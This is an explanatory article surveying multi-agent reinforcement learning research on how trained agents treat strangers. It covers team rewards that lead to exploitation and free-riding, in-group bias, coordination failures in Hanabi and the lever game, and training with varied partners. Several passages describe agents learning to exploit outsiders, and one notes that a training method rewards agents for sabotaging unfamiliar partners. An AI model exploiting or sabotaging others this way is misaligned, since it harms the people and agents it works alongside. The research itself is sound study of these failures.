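For each entry, the model estimates seven abilities θ, one per demand, and a single base rate ρ, all between 0 and 1. An entry's expected score in a scenario is the product of seven factors. Each demand contributes its θ if the scenario makes that demand and ρ if it doesn't. Because the factors are multiplied, strength in one ability can't fully make up for weakness in another.

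One entry from the winning team has a base rate of 0.84 and a reciprocity of 0.42, while an entry from a lower-ranked team has 0.81 and 0.83. In a scenario with none of the seven demands, the formula gives the winner's entry a higher expected score, about 0.29 compared with 0.22. If the scenario demands only reciprocity, the winner's entry has the lower expected score, about 0.14 compared with 0.23. However, its estimated ability as a visitor, in the minority among strangers, is higher, at 0.97 compared with 0.52.

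These estimates come from focal returns, so a high figure for reciprocity means that an entry earned a lot in scenarios labelled that way, whether or not the strangers in them did well. Some labels also apply to very few scenarios, so the estimates for those abilities are very uncertain.

Several learned entries had base rates about as high as the winner's. Tešić and colleagues suspect that these entries, too, had specialised in situations where cooperation brought no advantage. If so, the weakness in the ranking affected learned entries as well as hand-coded ones, although the hand-coded entries treated strangers worst.

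### Populations divided into teams

Radke, Larson and Brecht tested team rewards more directly by dividing a population into teams and letting every agent learn. In their prisoner's dilemma, agents rewarded with their team's average defected against other teams when cooperating gave the other agent a benefit b of 2 at a cost c of 1. They cooperated with everyone when b was 5.

In the small-benefit case, no team came out ahead, because each team defected against the other four and they defected in return. Two agents that cooperate get 1 point each, and two that defect get nothing. Each agent meets a teammate one time in five, so a population that cooperates only within its five teams earns a fifth of what it could.

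Agents cooperated at higher benefits in more than one set-up. Radke and colleagues tried several ways of dividing 30 agents into teams, with the benefit b at 5 or 10, and every division earned about as much as a single team of 30. They also studied credo, their name for the weights an agent puts on its own reward, its team's and everyone's. For this they used 25 agents in five teams, fixed b at 5, and varied the cost of cooperating (1, 2 or 3) and the chance of meeting a teammate (6%, 20% or 50%). Agents with a pure team reward learned to cooperate in five of these nine settings, although the researchers calculated that the incentives favoured defection in eight. When the cost was low, agents cooperated even if they put a fifth of the weight on their own reward.

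This is odd, because the agents can see which team they are facing. Cooperating with an outsider takes c from the team's reward and adds nothing to it in that round, however large b is.

Some arithmetic supports the researchers' guess that success with teammates reinforces cooperation in general. A team gains b − c when a member cooperates with a teammate instead of defecting, and c when a member defects against an outsider instead of cooperating. With b = 5 and c = 1, the first gain is four times the second, so an agent that has learned to cooperate with teammates gets only a weak signal to make an exception for outsiders. With b = 2 and c = 1, the two gains are equal, and the agents did learn the exception. With b = 5 and c = 3, the gain from defecting is larger, and cooperation did decline as the cost rose.

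If this account is right, outsiders benefited from a side effect of learning, because the team reward favoured defection. The cooperation was stable over a million episodes, but a better learner might discover that defecting earns an extra point.

Cleanup shows a milder form of exploitation, in which one team benefits from the others' cleaning without doing any itself. The six agents did better in two teams of three, or three teams of two, than as one team of six. In both cases they usually settled on two cleaners and four apple pickers. Two teams of three can supply one cleaner each. Two cleaners can't be split evenly among three teams, so two of those teams supplied one each and the third supplied none.

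In a typical run of the credo experiment where agents gave four fifths of the weight to their team's reward and the rest to their own, the four pickers gathered similar amounts, so the team without a cleaner earned about twice as much as each of the other two. Given the population's mean reward of 299, that is roughly 450 per member for the team without a cleaner and 225 per member for the others. The teams that cleaned therefore earned about what they would have under full sharing (230), and nearly all the extra reward went to the team without a cleaner.

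The Gini-based measure of equality barely reflects this. A split like the one above scores about 0.8 out of 1, and Radke and colleagues describe equality in these populations as high. But they also note in the teams paper that this division of labour requires one team to free ride, and that slight inequality could matter in the long run.

The third team free-rode because two cleaners were already at work. Adding a cleaner of its own would have meant picking fewer apples, and the extra cleaning would have increased its harvest too little to make up for the loss. Its reward included no incentive specifically for exploiting others. The outcome depended on the number of jobs and the number of teams available to fill them. If the same agents had been split into two larger teams, neither team would have free-ridden.

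### Group bias without a team reward

Agents can also learn to favour their own group when they share no reward. Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2025), in *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*, trained eight red and eight blue agents, each of which had its own neural network and received only its own reward. The agents began with random networks and no built-in preference for either colour.

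In the game, agents collect red, green or blue resources and then pair up by hitting one another with an interaction beam. The reward for an encounter is proportional to the dot product of the two agents' inventories, which is calculated by multiplying their holdings of each resource and adding the results. When an agent with three red items meets one with two red items, the reward is proportional to 6, but it is zero if the other agent has two green items instead. Body colour doesn't affect the reward, so an agent gains nothing by preferring partners of its own colour.

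The agents spent about half their episodes only with others of their own colour. In the other half, the groups ranged from all one colour to four of each. To measure bias, the researchers took copies of the agents that were no longer learning and let each choose between a motionless red agent and a motionless blue one.

Agents of both colours preferred agents of their own colour. The preference was strongest in agents that had never met the other colour and weaker in those that had interacted with it more. This is probably because a network that learns from pixels has to learn which sights lead to reward, and it learns this sooner for the colour it meets more often.

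Several variations support this account:

- When a wall separated the groups, so that they could see each other but not interact, the bias was at its maximum. Seeing outsiders did not help without rewarding contact.
- When the map put most agents in small cells where the only possible partner was of the other colour, the bias disappeared.
- When the researchers made the two colours more alike, using shades of purple, the bias shrank.

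The researchers also repeated the main experiment with only one kind of resource per episode. This kept the groups from developing different habits about what to collect, which might have made same-colour partners more rewarding.

Any contact with the other colour during training made the bias fade eventually. Köster and colleagues report in the published abstract that agents took longer to unlearn the bias than to acquire it. The conditions were also unusually good for unlearning, because agents could not permanently avoid the other colour and earned as much reward from encounters with it as with their own. An agent that can choose whom it interacts with might never get enough experience with the other colour to unlearn the bias.

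Whom an agent meets depends partly on who approaches it, so other agents' bias can maintain the pattern too. Agents trained on an even mix of colours also ended up interacting more with their own colour when the researchers placed them among biased agents.

Unfamiliarity also made agents worse at telling outsiders apart. In one version, each group had one bad partner, and meeting it froze both agents for longer than usual. When the delay was very long, agents learned to avoid the bad partner in both groups. When it was moderate, they were better at identifying the bad partner in their own group than in the other. A larger gap in this ability correlated with a stronger group bias (0.63), though the sample was only 13 runs.

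Judging partners individually can take a lot of effort and be slow to learn. Duenez-Guzman, Comanescu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Perceptual interventions ameliorate statistical discrimination in learning agents* that agents trade off the effort of evaluating a partner against the quality of the decision, and that this can bias them based on conspicuous but irrelevant features.

None of this amounts to exploitation, because the agents in the colour experiment chose whom to approach and had no way to take reward from a partner. Outsiders did lose opportunities, which can be serious if most of the work, trade or help in a system passes between agents that prefer their own kind.

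### Three separate causes

These experiments involve three causes that often occur together: an objective that omits outsiders, the ability to recognise teammates, and unequal familiarity.

| Case | Objective covers only the team | Agents can tell who is in their group | Less experience with outsiders | Conduct toward outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest winner, Territory: Rooms | yes | yes | not applicable (hand-coded) | attack |
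| MeltingTeam, prisoner's dilemma | yes (contest score) | no | yes | cooperation |
| Reward-sharing teams, b = 2, c = 1 | yes | yes | no | defection |
| Reward-sharing teams, b = 5, c = 1 | yes | yes | no | cooperation |
| Colour groups, mostly with their own | no team reward | yes | yes | avoidance |
| Colour groups, mostly with the other | no team reward | yes | no | no bias |

When a team's objective omits outsiders, exploiting them is worthwhile wherever the team can gain from their loss. This omission doesn't always lead to exploitation, since the reward-sharing teams didn't exploit outsiders when the benefit of cooperation was large. Where the omission does cause exploitation, the direct remedy is to include outsiders' rewards in the objective, with enough weight to exceed what the team gains at their expense.

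Agents that can recognize their teammates can treat outsiders differently. Without that ability, they have to treat everyone much the same, which is good for outsiders only if they generally cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, the contest winner had no rule for spotting teammates and preferred the tokens for defection, so its agents tended to defect against each other as well as against outsiders. It was among the weakest entries in that game.

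Hiding group labels can remove a bias that depends on them. Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, found that language-model agents trusted their own group more when labels were visible, but not when they were hidden. But the contest entries had no labels, and their designers used a few turns and a beam to signal group membership instead.

Unequal familiarity can put outsiders at a disadvantage even when the agents gain nothing from it. The remedy is contact with outsiders that earns reward during training, and changing whose reward counts may do little. But contact won't stop agents from defecting when defection earns more reward. Agents in the reward-sharing teams met members of each of the other teams as often as their own teammates, and they learned to defect in those meetings when the benefit of cooperation was small.

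## Why do agents trained together fail with partners trained apart?

A stranger can have the same goal as a team and still work badly with it, because the stranger doesn't know the conventions the team settled on in training. Both sides lose when conventions clash, whereas the winners of the Melting Pot contest gained by exploiting strangers.

### The lever game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues give a simple example in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020). Two players who can't communicate each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they get its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine of the levers look alike and have a reward of 1, while the tenth has a reward of 0.9.

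Suppose two agents learn this game together. A lever's expected reward is its reward for a match multiplied by the chance that the partner chooses it too. At first both agents choose at random, so the expected reward is 0.1 for each of the nine levers and 0.09 for the tenth. If the agents happen to match on the fourth lever a few times, each starts choosing it slightly more often, which raises its expected reward for the other. Before long both choose it every time and earn 1 per round, the maximum.

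A second pair trained the same way may settle on any of the nine levers. Agents from different pairs therefore choose the same lever about one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11.

Two strangers would do much better choosing the tenth lever, because it is the only one they can both single out. It would earn them 0.9, and it would still be their best choice if it paid only 0.12. Self-play doesn't teach agents to choose it, because two agents that learn together can settle on the same one of the other levers and earn 1. When Hu and colleagues ran the experiment, self-play agents earned 1 with their training partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other training runs.

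### Hanabi

Most research on this problem uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, ranked 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one stack per colour in ascending order. Players can see everyone's cards except their own.

On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a shared token to give a hint. A hint identifies every card of one colour or rank in a partner's hand. The team earns one point for each card it plays correctly, up to 25. Three wrong plays end the game, and under the published rules the team then scores zero.

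In the card game Hanabi, a team can give at most 29 hints, too few to identify both the colour and the rank of every card it needs to play. Good players therefore give hints extra meaning. If a team names a card's colour only when the card is ready to play, "this card is green" also means "play this card". Many other codes would work about as well, and the whole team receives the same score, so Hanabi tests coordination without conflict of interest.

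Bard and colleagues' best general-purpose learning agent averaged 22.7 points in two-player Hanabi with its training partner, but teams that combined agents from different training runs scored just above zero. In 2020, Hu and colleagues tested SAD, then the leading reinforcement learning method for Hanabi. Its agents averaged 23.97 points when playing with the partners they trained with and 2.52 when paired with agents from other training runs. In one mismatched pair, an agent named a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took this to mean "play your second card", and a few such mistakes are enough to end a game.

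The gap persists in newer agents that use common training settings. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained agents with PPO, the widely used algorithm from the SocialJax experiments, in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025). Two-player teams scored 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. Four-player teams scored 24.59 in self-play and 0.31 in cross-play, probably because a larger team brings together more incompatible codes. The researchers nearly closed the gap by changing one training setting, described below.

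Cross-play usually pairs agents trained with the same code from different random starting points. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes cross-play too easy. They trained agents to play Yokai, a newer cooperative game, using 11 versions of Other-Play (explained in the next section) that differed in technical details. Agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, so the usual test seems adequate, at least for this method.

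Self-play doesn't always lead to incompatible conventions. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), simulated drivers from separate training runs did about as well with each other as with their own training partners. Driving may involve fewer arbitrary choices than Hanabi because lanes and directions of travel already settle much of what drivers would otherwise have to coordinate.

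### Other-Play

One remedy is to stop agents from relying on arbitrary choices during training. Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest expected return:

π* = argmax J(π₁, π₂)

Here J is the expected return when the first player follows π₁ and the second follows π₂. Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, relabels the second player's game at random:

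π* = argmax E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

The symbol φ stands for a symmetry, a way of relabelling the game that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged. E_φ is the average over all symmetries.

In the lever game, any relabelling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry. During Other-Play training, an agent that always chooses the fourth lever has a partner whose fourth lever could be any of the nine, so the pair earns 0.11 on average. The tenth lever has no equivalent, so relabelling leaves it in place and the pair still earns 0.9 by choosing it. Other-Play agents therefore choose the tenth lever, both in training and with strangers.

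In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable. Other-Play gives each player its own random colour scheme in every training game, so the agents can't develop a code that gives red a special meaning. This raised SAD's cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Training the agents to predict which of their own cards were playable gave a score of 17.65 without Other-Play and 22.07 with it.

Other-Play assumes that the designers know the game's symmetries, which are obvious in a card game but may not be in a warehouse or on a road. The method in *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) learns them from play instead, though Forkel and colleagues point out that the learned symmetries are approximate and may be incomplete. Other-Play also assumes that the stranger's designers chose the same method.

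Even then, some arbitrary conventions survive. Hu and colleagues found an Other-Play agent that used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours can't prevent this, because the code treats all colours alike. Ranks aren't interchangeable, since players must play a 1 before a 2. Other-Play agents tend to develop codes based on rank. In later tests, Other-Play agents averaged 22.81 points with a partner that used rank hints in this way and 4.05 with one that relied on colour hints.

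### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning prevents agents from reading hidden meanings into their partners' past actions. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) illustrate it with a small game in *Off-Belief Learning*. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, with equal probability, and Bob can guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points, a wrong one loses them 10, and declining to guess earns 0.5. Before Bob chooses, Alice can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, or end the game and earn 1 point.

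Self-play agents learn to use the light as a signal, but "on" means cat in some runs and dog in others. Two agents from different runs therefore earn 10 if their meanings match and −10 if they don't. Agents that haven't trained together do better to give up some reward to let Bob see the animal, which guarantees 5.

An off-belief agent assumes that a fixed policy π₀, usually random play, produced every past action, but that everyone will play well from now on, following the policy it is learning, π₁. It values a situation as follows:

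V(h) = E[ V_π₁(s) ], with s drawn from B_π₀(s | h)

Here h is what the agent has observed and s is a possible state of the game, including what the agent can't see. B_π₀ gives the probability of each state if everyone had followed π₀ so far.

If Bob believes that Alice used the light at random, he learns nothing about the animal from it. Guessing is then worth 0 on average, so he declines and the pair gets 0.5. But if Alice gives up some reward to show him the animal, he will guess correctly. Alice therefore reveals the animal, because that is worth 5, compared with 1 for ending the game and 0.5 for using the light.

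The distinction between past and future is essential because Alice would have no reason to give up 5 points to inform Bob if she expected his future moves to be random too.

For a given π₀ and a fixed amount of randomness in the agents' choices, this procedure has only one solution, so separate training runs should reach the same policy. In two-player Hanabi, the agents averaged 20.92 out of 25 points in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play, so a team can score nearly 21 without any conventions.

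To improve the scores, Hu and colleagues repeated the procedure, using the policy from each level as π₀ for the next. A level-2 agent assumes that its partner gave hints the way a level-1 agent would, so it can infer a little more from them. By level 4, the scores were 24.10 and 23.76. The agents had reintroduced conventions, but every training run adds them in the same order.

Partners still have to be at similar levels to play well together. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, paired agents from five levels. Level-1 agents scored an average of 21.09 with each other but 19.33 with a level-5 agent. When a level-5 agent played a card right after a level-1 partner had named the card's colour, the play failed 13.3% of the time, compared with about 1% when the partner was also at level 5. The level-5 agent apparently took a plain statement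 about colour as a signal to play the card.

Off-belief learning also fails completely in the lever game. The players choose at the same moment, so there are no past actions to reinterpret and the method reduces to ordinary self-play. Designers can avoid this by treating one player as secretly moving first, but Hu and colleagues note that the choice of order may change the resulting policy, so designers would presumably have to agree on the order too. An off-belief agent also cannot work out a new convention with its partner during a game, which people often do.

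### A simpler remedy and its limits

Forkel and colleagues got better Hanabi results without either method. Many learning algorithms give agents a small bonus for varying their choices, called an entropy bonus, so that they don't settle on one behaviour too early. The researchers made this bonus larger than usual and, after training, had each agent always take the action to which it assigned the highest probability.

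| Method, two-player Hanabi | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with Other-Play and card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 |
| PPO, small entropy bonus | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| PPO, larger entropy bonus | 24.48 | 24.45 |

The larger bonus also raised the four-player cross-play score from 0.31 to 24.10, so some of the gap in earlier work came from a training setting that researchers had chosen without checking how it affected play with partners trained separately.

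Forkel and colleagues proved that, in an idealised form of learning, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy, which doesn't depend on arbitrary labels but may be bad. In a version of the cat-and-dog game, they raised the penalty for showing Bob the animal to 8. Showing him the animal was still the best choice for strangers, but Alice ended the game instead, because the bonus kept Bob's guesses too random to make up for the penalty. In Yokai, the gap closed only once the agents had become very poor players.

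The same remedy would fail in the lever game. While both players choose almost at random, each of the nine equal levers earns about 0.1 on average and the tenth about 0.09, so the lever that strangers should choose looks like the worst one.

### Language models and the light bulb

Language models can choose incompatible conventions even though they have already learned many human ones and don't need to play a game thousands of times to learn it. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave the cat-and-dog game to a range of models. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro noted that there was no real reason to prefer either meaning of the light, then used "on" for cat. GPT-5.2 called "on" for dog the natural convention and guessed wrong.

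Newer and larger models weren't reliably better. Two small models usually chose the safe option of revealing the animal, while several larger ones used the light. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 revealed the animal more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol revealed it much less often than the older GPT-5.2.

A short written rule against relying on arbitrary conventions led the models to choose the safe option consistently. This is somewhat like Other-Play, because separate developers agree on a general principle without agreeing on specific conventions. But the rule also made models too cautious in games where they could have developed a convention as they played.

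The words in a game's description sometimes help partners coordinate. In one game, programs written by different models coordinated almost perfectly by matching letters to numbers in order. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) gives preliminary evidence that different language models can also work together in full games of Hanabi. Teams that mixed two models scored between the two models' self-play scores. The models had not trained together on a team reward, so they had no private code.

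### Measuring conventions directly

A drop in cross-play scores shows that agents relied on a convention but not which one. Fukushima and Puphal looked for the conventions themselves. Each time a player plays a card in Hanabi, they calculate the chance that the play will fail, using only the visible cards and the literal content of the hints. Their measure, the convention gap, compares this with what happened:

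convention gap = average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate

Level-5 agents, for example, often play a card immediately after their partner names its colour. Judging only by the hint's literal meaning, such a play has a 41.1% chance of failing, but only 0.8% of these plays fail. The gap suggests that the hint also means "play this card", but doesn't prove it, because a partner that happened to hint mostly at playable cards would produce a gap too.

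Across all plays, the gap was 1.6 points for level-1 agents, which learn to take hints literally, 21.7 for level-5 agents, and 26.2 for people playing on a Hanabi website. A larger gap doesn't mean better play, since the people averaged 18.52 points a game, compared with 24.16 for the level-5 agents. Of the three agents in *The Convention Gap* (2026), which introduced the measure, the one with the largest gap also made the most failed plays.

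People and level-5 agents did about equally well at playing a card right after a hint about its colour. They differed mainly in their use of the finesse, a hint about one card that is meant to get the partner to play another. In 193 cases, a person played a card that no hint had touched, just after a colour hint about a different card. Based only on the literal information in the hints, these plays had an average 69.6% chance of failing, but only 5.7% failed. The agents rarely made such plays and gained little from them.

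The people on this website belong to a community that publishes its conventions and teaches them to newcomers. Even pairs with almost no recorded games together had a gap of 22.1 points. People in this community coordinate with strangers by learning the same conventions in advance, whereas level-1 agents do it by avoiding conventions. Shared conventions allow richer communication but don't help with a partner from outside the community.

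Fukushima and Puphal also blocked some of the level-5 agents' conventions to measure how much each contributed to the score. Blocking any one of the eight largest lowered the score only slightly, because the agents conveyed much of the same information in other ways. The eight separate losses added up to 0.77 points, but blocking all eight at once lowered the score by 1.84 points. A designer who finds and removes one private convention may therefore change an agent's behaviour very little.

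Finally, they trained a model to copy human play from 1,700 games. Researchers often use such clones in place of people, as in the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025). The clone kept the common convention of playing a card right after a colour hint, with a gap of 59.9 points in one frequent situation, but it lost the rarer human conventions. After a colour hint about a different card, its gap was −5.7 points, compared with 61.3 for people. When it played its newest card without a hint about it, it failed 95.5% of the time.

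A clone of level-5 agents kept most of their conventions when trained on the same amount of data as the human clone, so copying doesn't always fail. The human clone seems to have lost the conventions that appeared too rarely in its data.

The test may exaggerate the loss, however. The human clone always scored zero when it played with a copy of itself, so the researchers paired it with a level-5 agent, which doesn't use the finesse. A skilled person would probably misread that partner too. The clones in the coordination challenge also learned from far more games, about 148,000, and had further training, so they may preserve more human conventions. Still, an agent that does well with a clone may know only the most common ones.

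### Incompetence with a willing partner

These failures come from incompetence, not ill will. In Hanabi and the lever game, the agent and the stranger receive the same reward, so anything that lowers the stranger's reward, whether a misunderstanding or deliberate harm, lowers the agent's equally.

The remedies support this reading. Other-Play, off-belief learning and a larger entropy bonus all greatly improved results with partners the agents hadn't trained with, without changing whose reward the agents were pursuing. If that reward had given agents a reason to mistreat strangers, teaching them to coordinate would not have removed it.

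A low score with strangers is therefore weak evidence of how an agent is disposed to treat them. It helps to compare both sides' scores with those a competent, cooperative agent would have produced in the same situation. If both are lower, poor coordination is a likely cause, whereas exploitation usually leaves one side better off.

Giving outsiders' welfare more weight in the reward won't solve this problem. In the lever game, the partner's reward already counts in full, yet self-play agents choose the same lever as a separately trained partner only one time in nine. The agents need a different way of learning, a convention published in advance, or practice with a wide range of partners.

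The consequences of a coordination failure are no milder when neither agent had an incentive to cause harm. If two self-driving cars collide, for example, a passenger can be hurt just as badly.

An agent that coordinates well with strangers won't necessarily treat them well. Other-Play and off-belief learning both assume that the partner wants the same outcome. An agent good at predicting strangers could use that skill to help those who share its goals or to exploit those who don't.

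## Can training make agents good partners for strangers who share their goal?

Training with varied partners makes agents better at working with strangers who share their goal. In several tests from 2025 and 2026, agents trained this way outscored self-play agents when paired with new partners, in one case scoring 12 times as high. But the gains shrink when the strangers differ from the training partners, and most of the evidence comes from a single cooking game.

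### Joining a team of strangers

In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), Stone, Kaminka and colleagues challenged AI researchers to build an agent that works well with teammates it has never met. Their example is a bicycle accident in a park. The passers-by all want to help, but they don't know who has a phone or who can give first aid, and they don't all speak the same language. A good helper works out what the others can do and takes a job that still needs doing, so someone trained in first aid should step aside if another passer-by is a doctor.

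They also proposed a test for comparing two agents as teammates. Each agent in turn replaces a random member of a team that can do the task, and this is repeated with many teams. The agent with the higher total score is the better teammate, but only for the pool of teams in the test. This qualification applies to all the results below.

Sometimes a good teammate has to give up reward to teach. Stone and colleagues describe a teacher and a learner who take turns playing three slot machines and want to maximise their combined winnings. The teacher knows the odds and can play all three. The learner can play only the two worse ones, and always picks whichever has paid more on average so far.

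Suppose the best machine always pays 1, the middle one pays 1 in 80% of plays, and the worst pays 1 in 20%. The learner has tried each of its machines once, and by bad luck the middle one paid nothing and the worst one paid 1. Left alone, the learner will never go back to the middle machine, because the worst machine's average can't fall to zero. If the teacher plays the middle machine once, the pair loses 0.2 on average that turn. But the middle machine will probably pay out, and the learner will then soon switch to it and gain about 0.6 per turn. The teacher can plan this only because it knows how the learner chooses.

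### Inferring a teammate's type

Usually an agent has to find out how its teammate chooses. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, describe a common approach, in which the agent starts with a list of possible types. A type is a complete rule for behaving, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. The agent updates its beliefs as it watches:

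P(type | actions seen) ∝ P(type) × P(actions seen | type)

An agent might share a kitchen with one of two types of cook. A loader fetches onions on 90% of trips and plates on the rest, while a server fetches onions on 20% of trips. If the agent initially considers both types equally likely and then sees its partner fetch onions twice, the odds become 0.81 to 0.04, which is a 95% probability that the partner is a loader. The agent then picks the action with the best expected result for the team, which here is probably fetching plates.

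This works less well if the partner changes its habits. After 20 onion trips in a row, the partner would have to make 15 plate trips before the agent assigned "server" the higher probability. One remedy is to let the agent's beliefs drift back towards their starting values, so that old evidence counts for less.

The list of types can come from experts, recorded behaviour or reinforcement learning. One research group used agents that students had written for an assignment. Many newer methods replace the list with a neural network that summarises a teammate's behaviour as a set of numbers. In either case, the agent will struggle with a stranger who behaves unlike any teammate it has prepared for.

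### Teams that change, and several agents joining at once

The type approach extends to teams whose members come and go. The method in *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022) keeps a separate summary for each teammate, deletes it when the teammate leaves, and starts a new one when another joins. It can handle unfamiliar teammates if they behave like some earlier teammates.

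Cooperation is harder when several trained agents join several strangers, as when two companies' robots share a warehouse. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) uses a small game to show that copying one good ad hoc teammate isn't enough. Three players each choose 0 or 1, and they win if exactly one of them chooses 1. Strangers choose 1 a third of the time.

An agent alone with two strangers wins 4/9 of rounds whatever it does. If it chooses 1, it needs both strangers to choose 0, which happens with probability 2/3 × 2/3. If it chooses 0, it needs exactly one stranger to choose 1, which is equally likely. Training therefore favors neither choice, and the agent might learn to choose 1 every time. Two copies of that agent playing with one stranger would lose every round. Even with a better policy, two identical copies that choose independently can win at most 4/9 of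 rounds. But if one agent always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, they win whenever the stranger chooses 0, which is 2/3 of the time.

Wang, Durugkar and colleagues therefore train their agents together, alongside varying numbers of strangers. Each agent learns to predict what all the others see and do, and bases its actions partly on an internal summary of those predictions. The strangers came from teams trained with five different algorithms. The tasks were a chase and four battles from the video game StarCraft II. The method outperformed the alternatives in three of the five tasks. It scored lower with teams from new training runs than with the teams it had practised with.

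*Shapley Machine* (2025), a follow-up, uses the same five sources of strangers and takes all the strangers in an episode from one source. Those strangers have trained with each other, so the test is more like merging two teams than bringing together separate individuals.

### Practising with a population

Most recent methods give an agent many partners to practise with. The best-known recipe, Fictitious Co-Play, dates from 2021. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*, set it out as follows:

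1. Train several agents by self-play, each from a different random starting point.
2. Save a copy of each at an early, a middle and a final stage of training.
3. Freeze all the copies, so that they no longer learn.
4. Train one new agent, the cooperator, with a partner drawn at random from the frozen copies in each episode.

With K partners, the cooperator's policy π maximises its average result across them:

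(1/K) × [ J(π, π₁) + J(π, π₂) + … + J(π, π_K) ]

J is the expected shared return, as before. The half-trained copies stand in for less skilled partners. Freezing the partners matters because, if they kept learning, they could settle on new conventions with the cooperator, as in self-play.

Suppose the population in the lever game has nine partners, each of which always chooses a different one of the nine equal levers. In a single round, the cooperator can match only one partner in nine. But if the game lasts ten rounds and players see each other's choices, it can copy its partner's first choice from the second round on, scoring about 9.1 points out of 10 on average. Other-Play avoids arbitrary conventions, whereas a cooperator trained on a population learns to recognise them, though it needs time with each partner to do so.

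Separate training runs don't guarantee variety. In one of Teiletche and colleagues' tests, two agents had to meet at any of four equally good landmarks. Populations of four self-play agents covered 2.8 landmarks on average, and in one population all four agents went to the same place. Four agents choosing at random would cover 2.7, so in this game having too few partners is a simpler explanation than the collapse the researchers describe.

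Maximum-entropy populations add an explicit reward for variety. The partners train together, and each receives

team reward + η × H(average policy)

H is entropy, which measures how evenly choices are spread, and η sets the size of the bonus. If one partner always turns left and another always turns right, their average policy is an even split and the bonus is at its maximum. But two partners that each turn at random get the same bonus, so the bonus doesn't distinguish different strategies from random behavior.

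This method also makes the cooperator practise more with difficult partners. It ranks the partners by how well the cooperator does with them. With four partners and the settings Teiletche and colleagues used, the easiest partner appears in 10% of episodes and the hardest in 40%.

A third method, CoMeDi, trains partners one at a time and rewards each new one for doing badly with whichever existing partner suits it best. This encourages new conventions, but it also rewards sabotage, because an agent can stop working when it recognises an unfamiliar partner. To prevent this, CoMeDi has the new agent play with an existing partner for part of an episode, then continue with a copy of itself. It rewards the agent for scoring well from there, so earlier sabotage would lower its reward.

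### New partners and new places

A generative model can produce as many partners as needed, whereas a population contains a limited number. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) train a network to compress a recorded game into a few numbers that describe how a player behaved, and then to reproduce that player's actions from those numbers. Giving the network new numbers produces new partners, including blends of the original players.

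The generative model can't produce strategies that are missing from its training data. In one kitchen, players could make onion or tomato soup, but the CoMeDi population never used tomatoes. Neither the generative model trained on that population nor the cooperator trained with that model used them.

Changing the layout every episode also helps, because agents can't memorise one routine and have to respond to what is in front of them. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested whether varied environments are enough. In a foraging game with two goals, two agents earned reward only by staying at the same goal. Agents trained with fixed goals failed when the goals moved, even if they had practised with a population of partners. Agents trained by self-play with moving goals coped with new positions but did worse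 with new partners.

The researchers then combined the two approaches by training a population of partners and then a cooperator to work with them, both in many layouts. When both the partner and the goals were new, agents trained through self-play in varied layouts earned about half as much reward as those trained with the combined method.

They also tested the combination in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, cook soup and serve it. The combined method had not trained in any of the five kitchens normally used for testing, yet it scored higher on average there than methods that had trained separately in each one. In 100 other kitchens that were new to every method, the methods trained in a single kitchen failed, and the combined method beat self-play trained in varied kitchens. These were cross-play tests within each method.

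Zhang and colleagues measured how much the partners' choices differed in the same situations. Their own population scored 0.30, about the same as Fictitious Co-Play (0.31) and well below CoMeDi (0.43), so differences between partners don't explain the result. The variety of kitchens and an added task of predicting what would happen next seem to have mattered more.

### Blocking states

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, create varied practice partners without changing the environment. They choose a state of the game, such as a cook standing in a particular spot, and penalise the partners for going near it, so the partners have to find another way to do the job. The cooperator doesn't know which state is off limits, so it has to adapt to what its partner does. As training continues, the method blocks essential states less often, because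 the cooperator learns little from a partner that can't, for example, pick up a plate.

They tested this on a grid where four agents must reach four different goals. There are 24 ways to assign the agents to the goals, so separately trained agents often disagree. The table shows average returns in this game and in an Overcooked kitchen called Counter Circuit:

| Training method | Four goals, own partners | Four goals, partners from other runs | Counter Circuit, partners from other runs |
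|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 990 | 77 | 32 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 987 | 236 | 107 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 960 | 128 | 83 |
| Generative partners | 943 | 146 | 74 |
| Self-play in varied kitchens | not tested | not tested | 52 |
| State blocking | 982 | 957 | 168 |

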